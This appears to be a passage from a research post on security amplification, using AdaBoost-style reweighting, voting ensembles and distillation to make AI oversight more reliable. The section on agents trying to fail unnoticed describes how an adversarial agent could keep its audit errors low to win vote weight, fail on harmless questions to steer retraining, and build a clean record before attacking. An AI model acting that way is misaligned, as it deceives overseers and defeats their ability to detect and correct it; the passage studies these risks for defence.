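The new prompt is slightly worse than the old one in a single call, but a vote among several calls fails less than a seventh as often with it. Refocusing spreads the failures more evenly, so independent calls share fewer of them and voting can remove more.

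This works only if some available prompt is right more often than wrong on the hard inputs. If every prompt leaves the agent open to the same persuasive argument, reweighting can't help, just as no decision stump could learn the spam rule that depended on two words. A different decomposition might still help, because an agent that accepts a long argument as a whole may notice that one step does not follow from the previous one.

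Rare failures are also hard to find by checking random inputs. If the policy fails on one input in a million, an overseer needs a million checks on average to find a failure. An attacker can instead search for an input that nobody has checked. AdaBoost can make a vote right on every example in a fixed training set, but this does not guarantee that the vote will be right on an attack outside the set.

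Christiano wanted security amplification to repair weaknesses without anyone first discovering them, partly to remain secure against adversaries smarter than the people doing the repairs. This stricter requirement rules out ordinary refocusing, which can repair only weaknesses that someone has already found. Shah adds that waiting for a more capable agent to notice its own weaknesses would probably take far too long. Randomly rewording questions meets Christiano's requirement because it does not depend on knowing which wording is dangerous.

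### When an agent is trying to fail unnoticed

An adversarial agent can choose where to fail, so its record on labelled questions may not predict what it does later. AdaBoost's vote weights make this worse. Suppose two honest agents each err on 5% of the weighted audit questions, while an adversary deliberately keeps its error to 0.1%. The honest agents receive vote weights of 1.47 each and the adversary 3.45, so it can outvote both together. Equal votes would at least let the two honest agents win whenever they agree.

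The adversary also controls what later agents can learn from refocusing. If it never fails during the audit, the next agent has no examples of its failures to train on. If it fails on harmless questions on purpose, later rounds will concentrate on those questions.

Measuring how often agents fail together runs into the same problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* considers debates in which a judge relies on evidence from a model, and suggests using past debates with the same model to calculate an upper bound on the remaining risk. The calculation uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity lies far above its average, given only its average and variance. Suppose we apply it to a vote in which each agent errs 1% of the time and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1. Even with unlimited voters, the inequality guarantees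 only that the vote fails at most 0.41% of the time, whereas with independent errors the risk would approach zero.

A judge could refuse to rely on the vote when this ceiling is too high, without needing to know why the errors are correlated. But the estimate needs a past record, and a patient adversary could build a clean one before attacking. The post also suggests borrowing methods that force agents to give more varied answers. These could reduce accidental overlap, but adversarial agents can vary their answers and still all propose something harmful.

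### What would count as a mistake?

To use AdaBoost, we have to know whether each answer is right. When many actions are acceptable, an action that differs from an example answer is not necessarily a mistake, and disagreement between agents is not evidence that any of them failed. One way around this is to boost the agents that judge proposals, since boosting can use the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The next judge could train on bad proposals that earlier judges approved and good ones they rejected.

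Refocusing still needs someone to label which actions are failures. Daniel Ziegler's research group tried training language models on their failures, and in episode *17* (2022) of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he discusses how to do this when no program can decide what counts as a failure. The overseer has to become more reliable as the system does. If a system fails 0.1% of the time and an overseer misjudges 1% of all actions, only about 9% of the actions the overseer flags are real failures. Refocusing would then train the next agent mainly on the overseer's mistakes.

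The overseer may also share the agent's weaknesses. Christiano warns that inputs which make people behave badly would do the same to a system that competently imitates people. If the same argument persuades both the agent and the overseer, the overseer would approve the failures that refocusing needs to find.

The number of rounds may matter less. Christiano imagines a policy that runs in one second, and he allows a day to build the amplified version, which is enough time for up to 86,400 calls in sequence. Human verdicts would probably take longer than the calls, so the overseer's time is likely to limit the number of rounds before the model's speed does.

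### Turning the ensemble back into one model

Repeated amplification also requires distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate the slow ensemble so that the next round can start from the fast model. Suppose the ensemble fails on 0.03% of inputs and the fast model introduces failures on another 0.1% by imitating it imperfectly. The fast model then fails on about 0.13% of inputs, mostly because of distillation. Christiano acknowledges that the learning procedure limits how reliable the result can be, and that distillation can introduce new weaknesses.

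Distillation also removes any complementary errors that boosting produced. The ensemble's members may have failed on different inputs, but fresh calls to the distilled model are again independent copies of one model. Any gain that carries over must come from the model imitating the ensemble's combined answers, including its answers to rare, difficult inputs that may hardly appear in ordinary training data.

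Refocusing may be easier to apply at this step than during the vote, because the ensemble can provide the labels. A developer could run the new model and the ensemble on many inputs, then give more weight in the next round of training to those where the two act differently. This would require fewer human verdicts, although a judge would still have to decide whether a different action is worse. The model would also learn the ensemble's mistakes, since comparing the two cannot reveal a failure they share.
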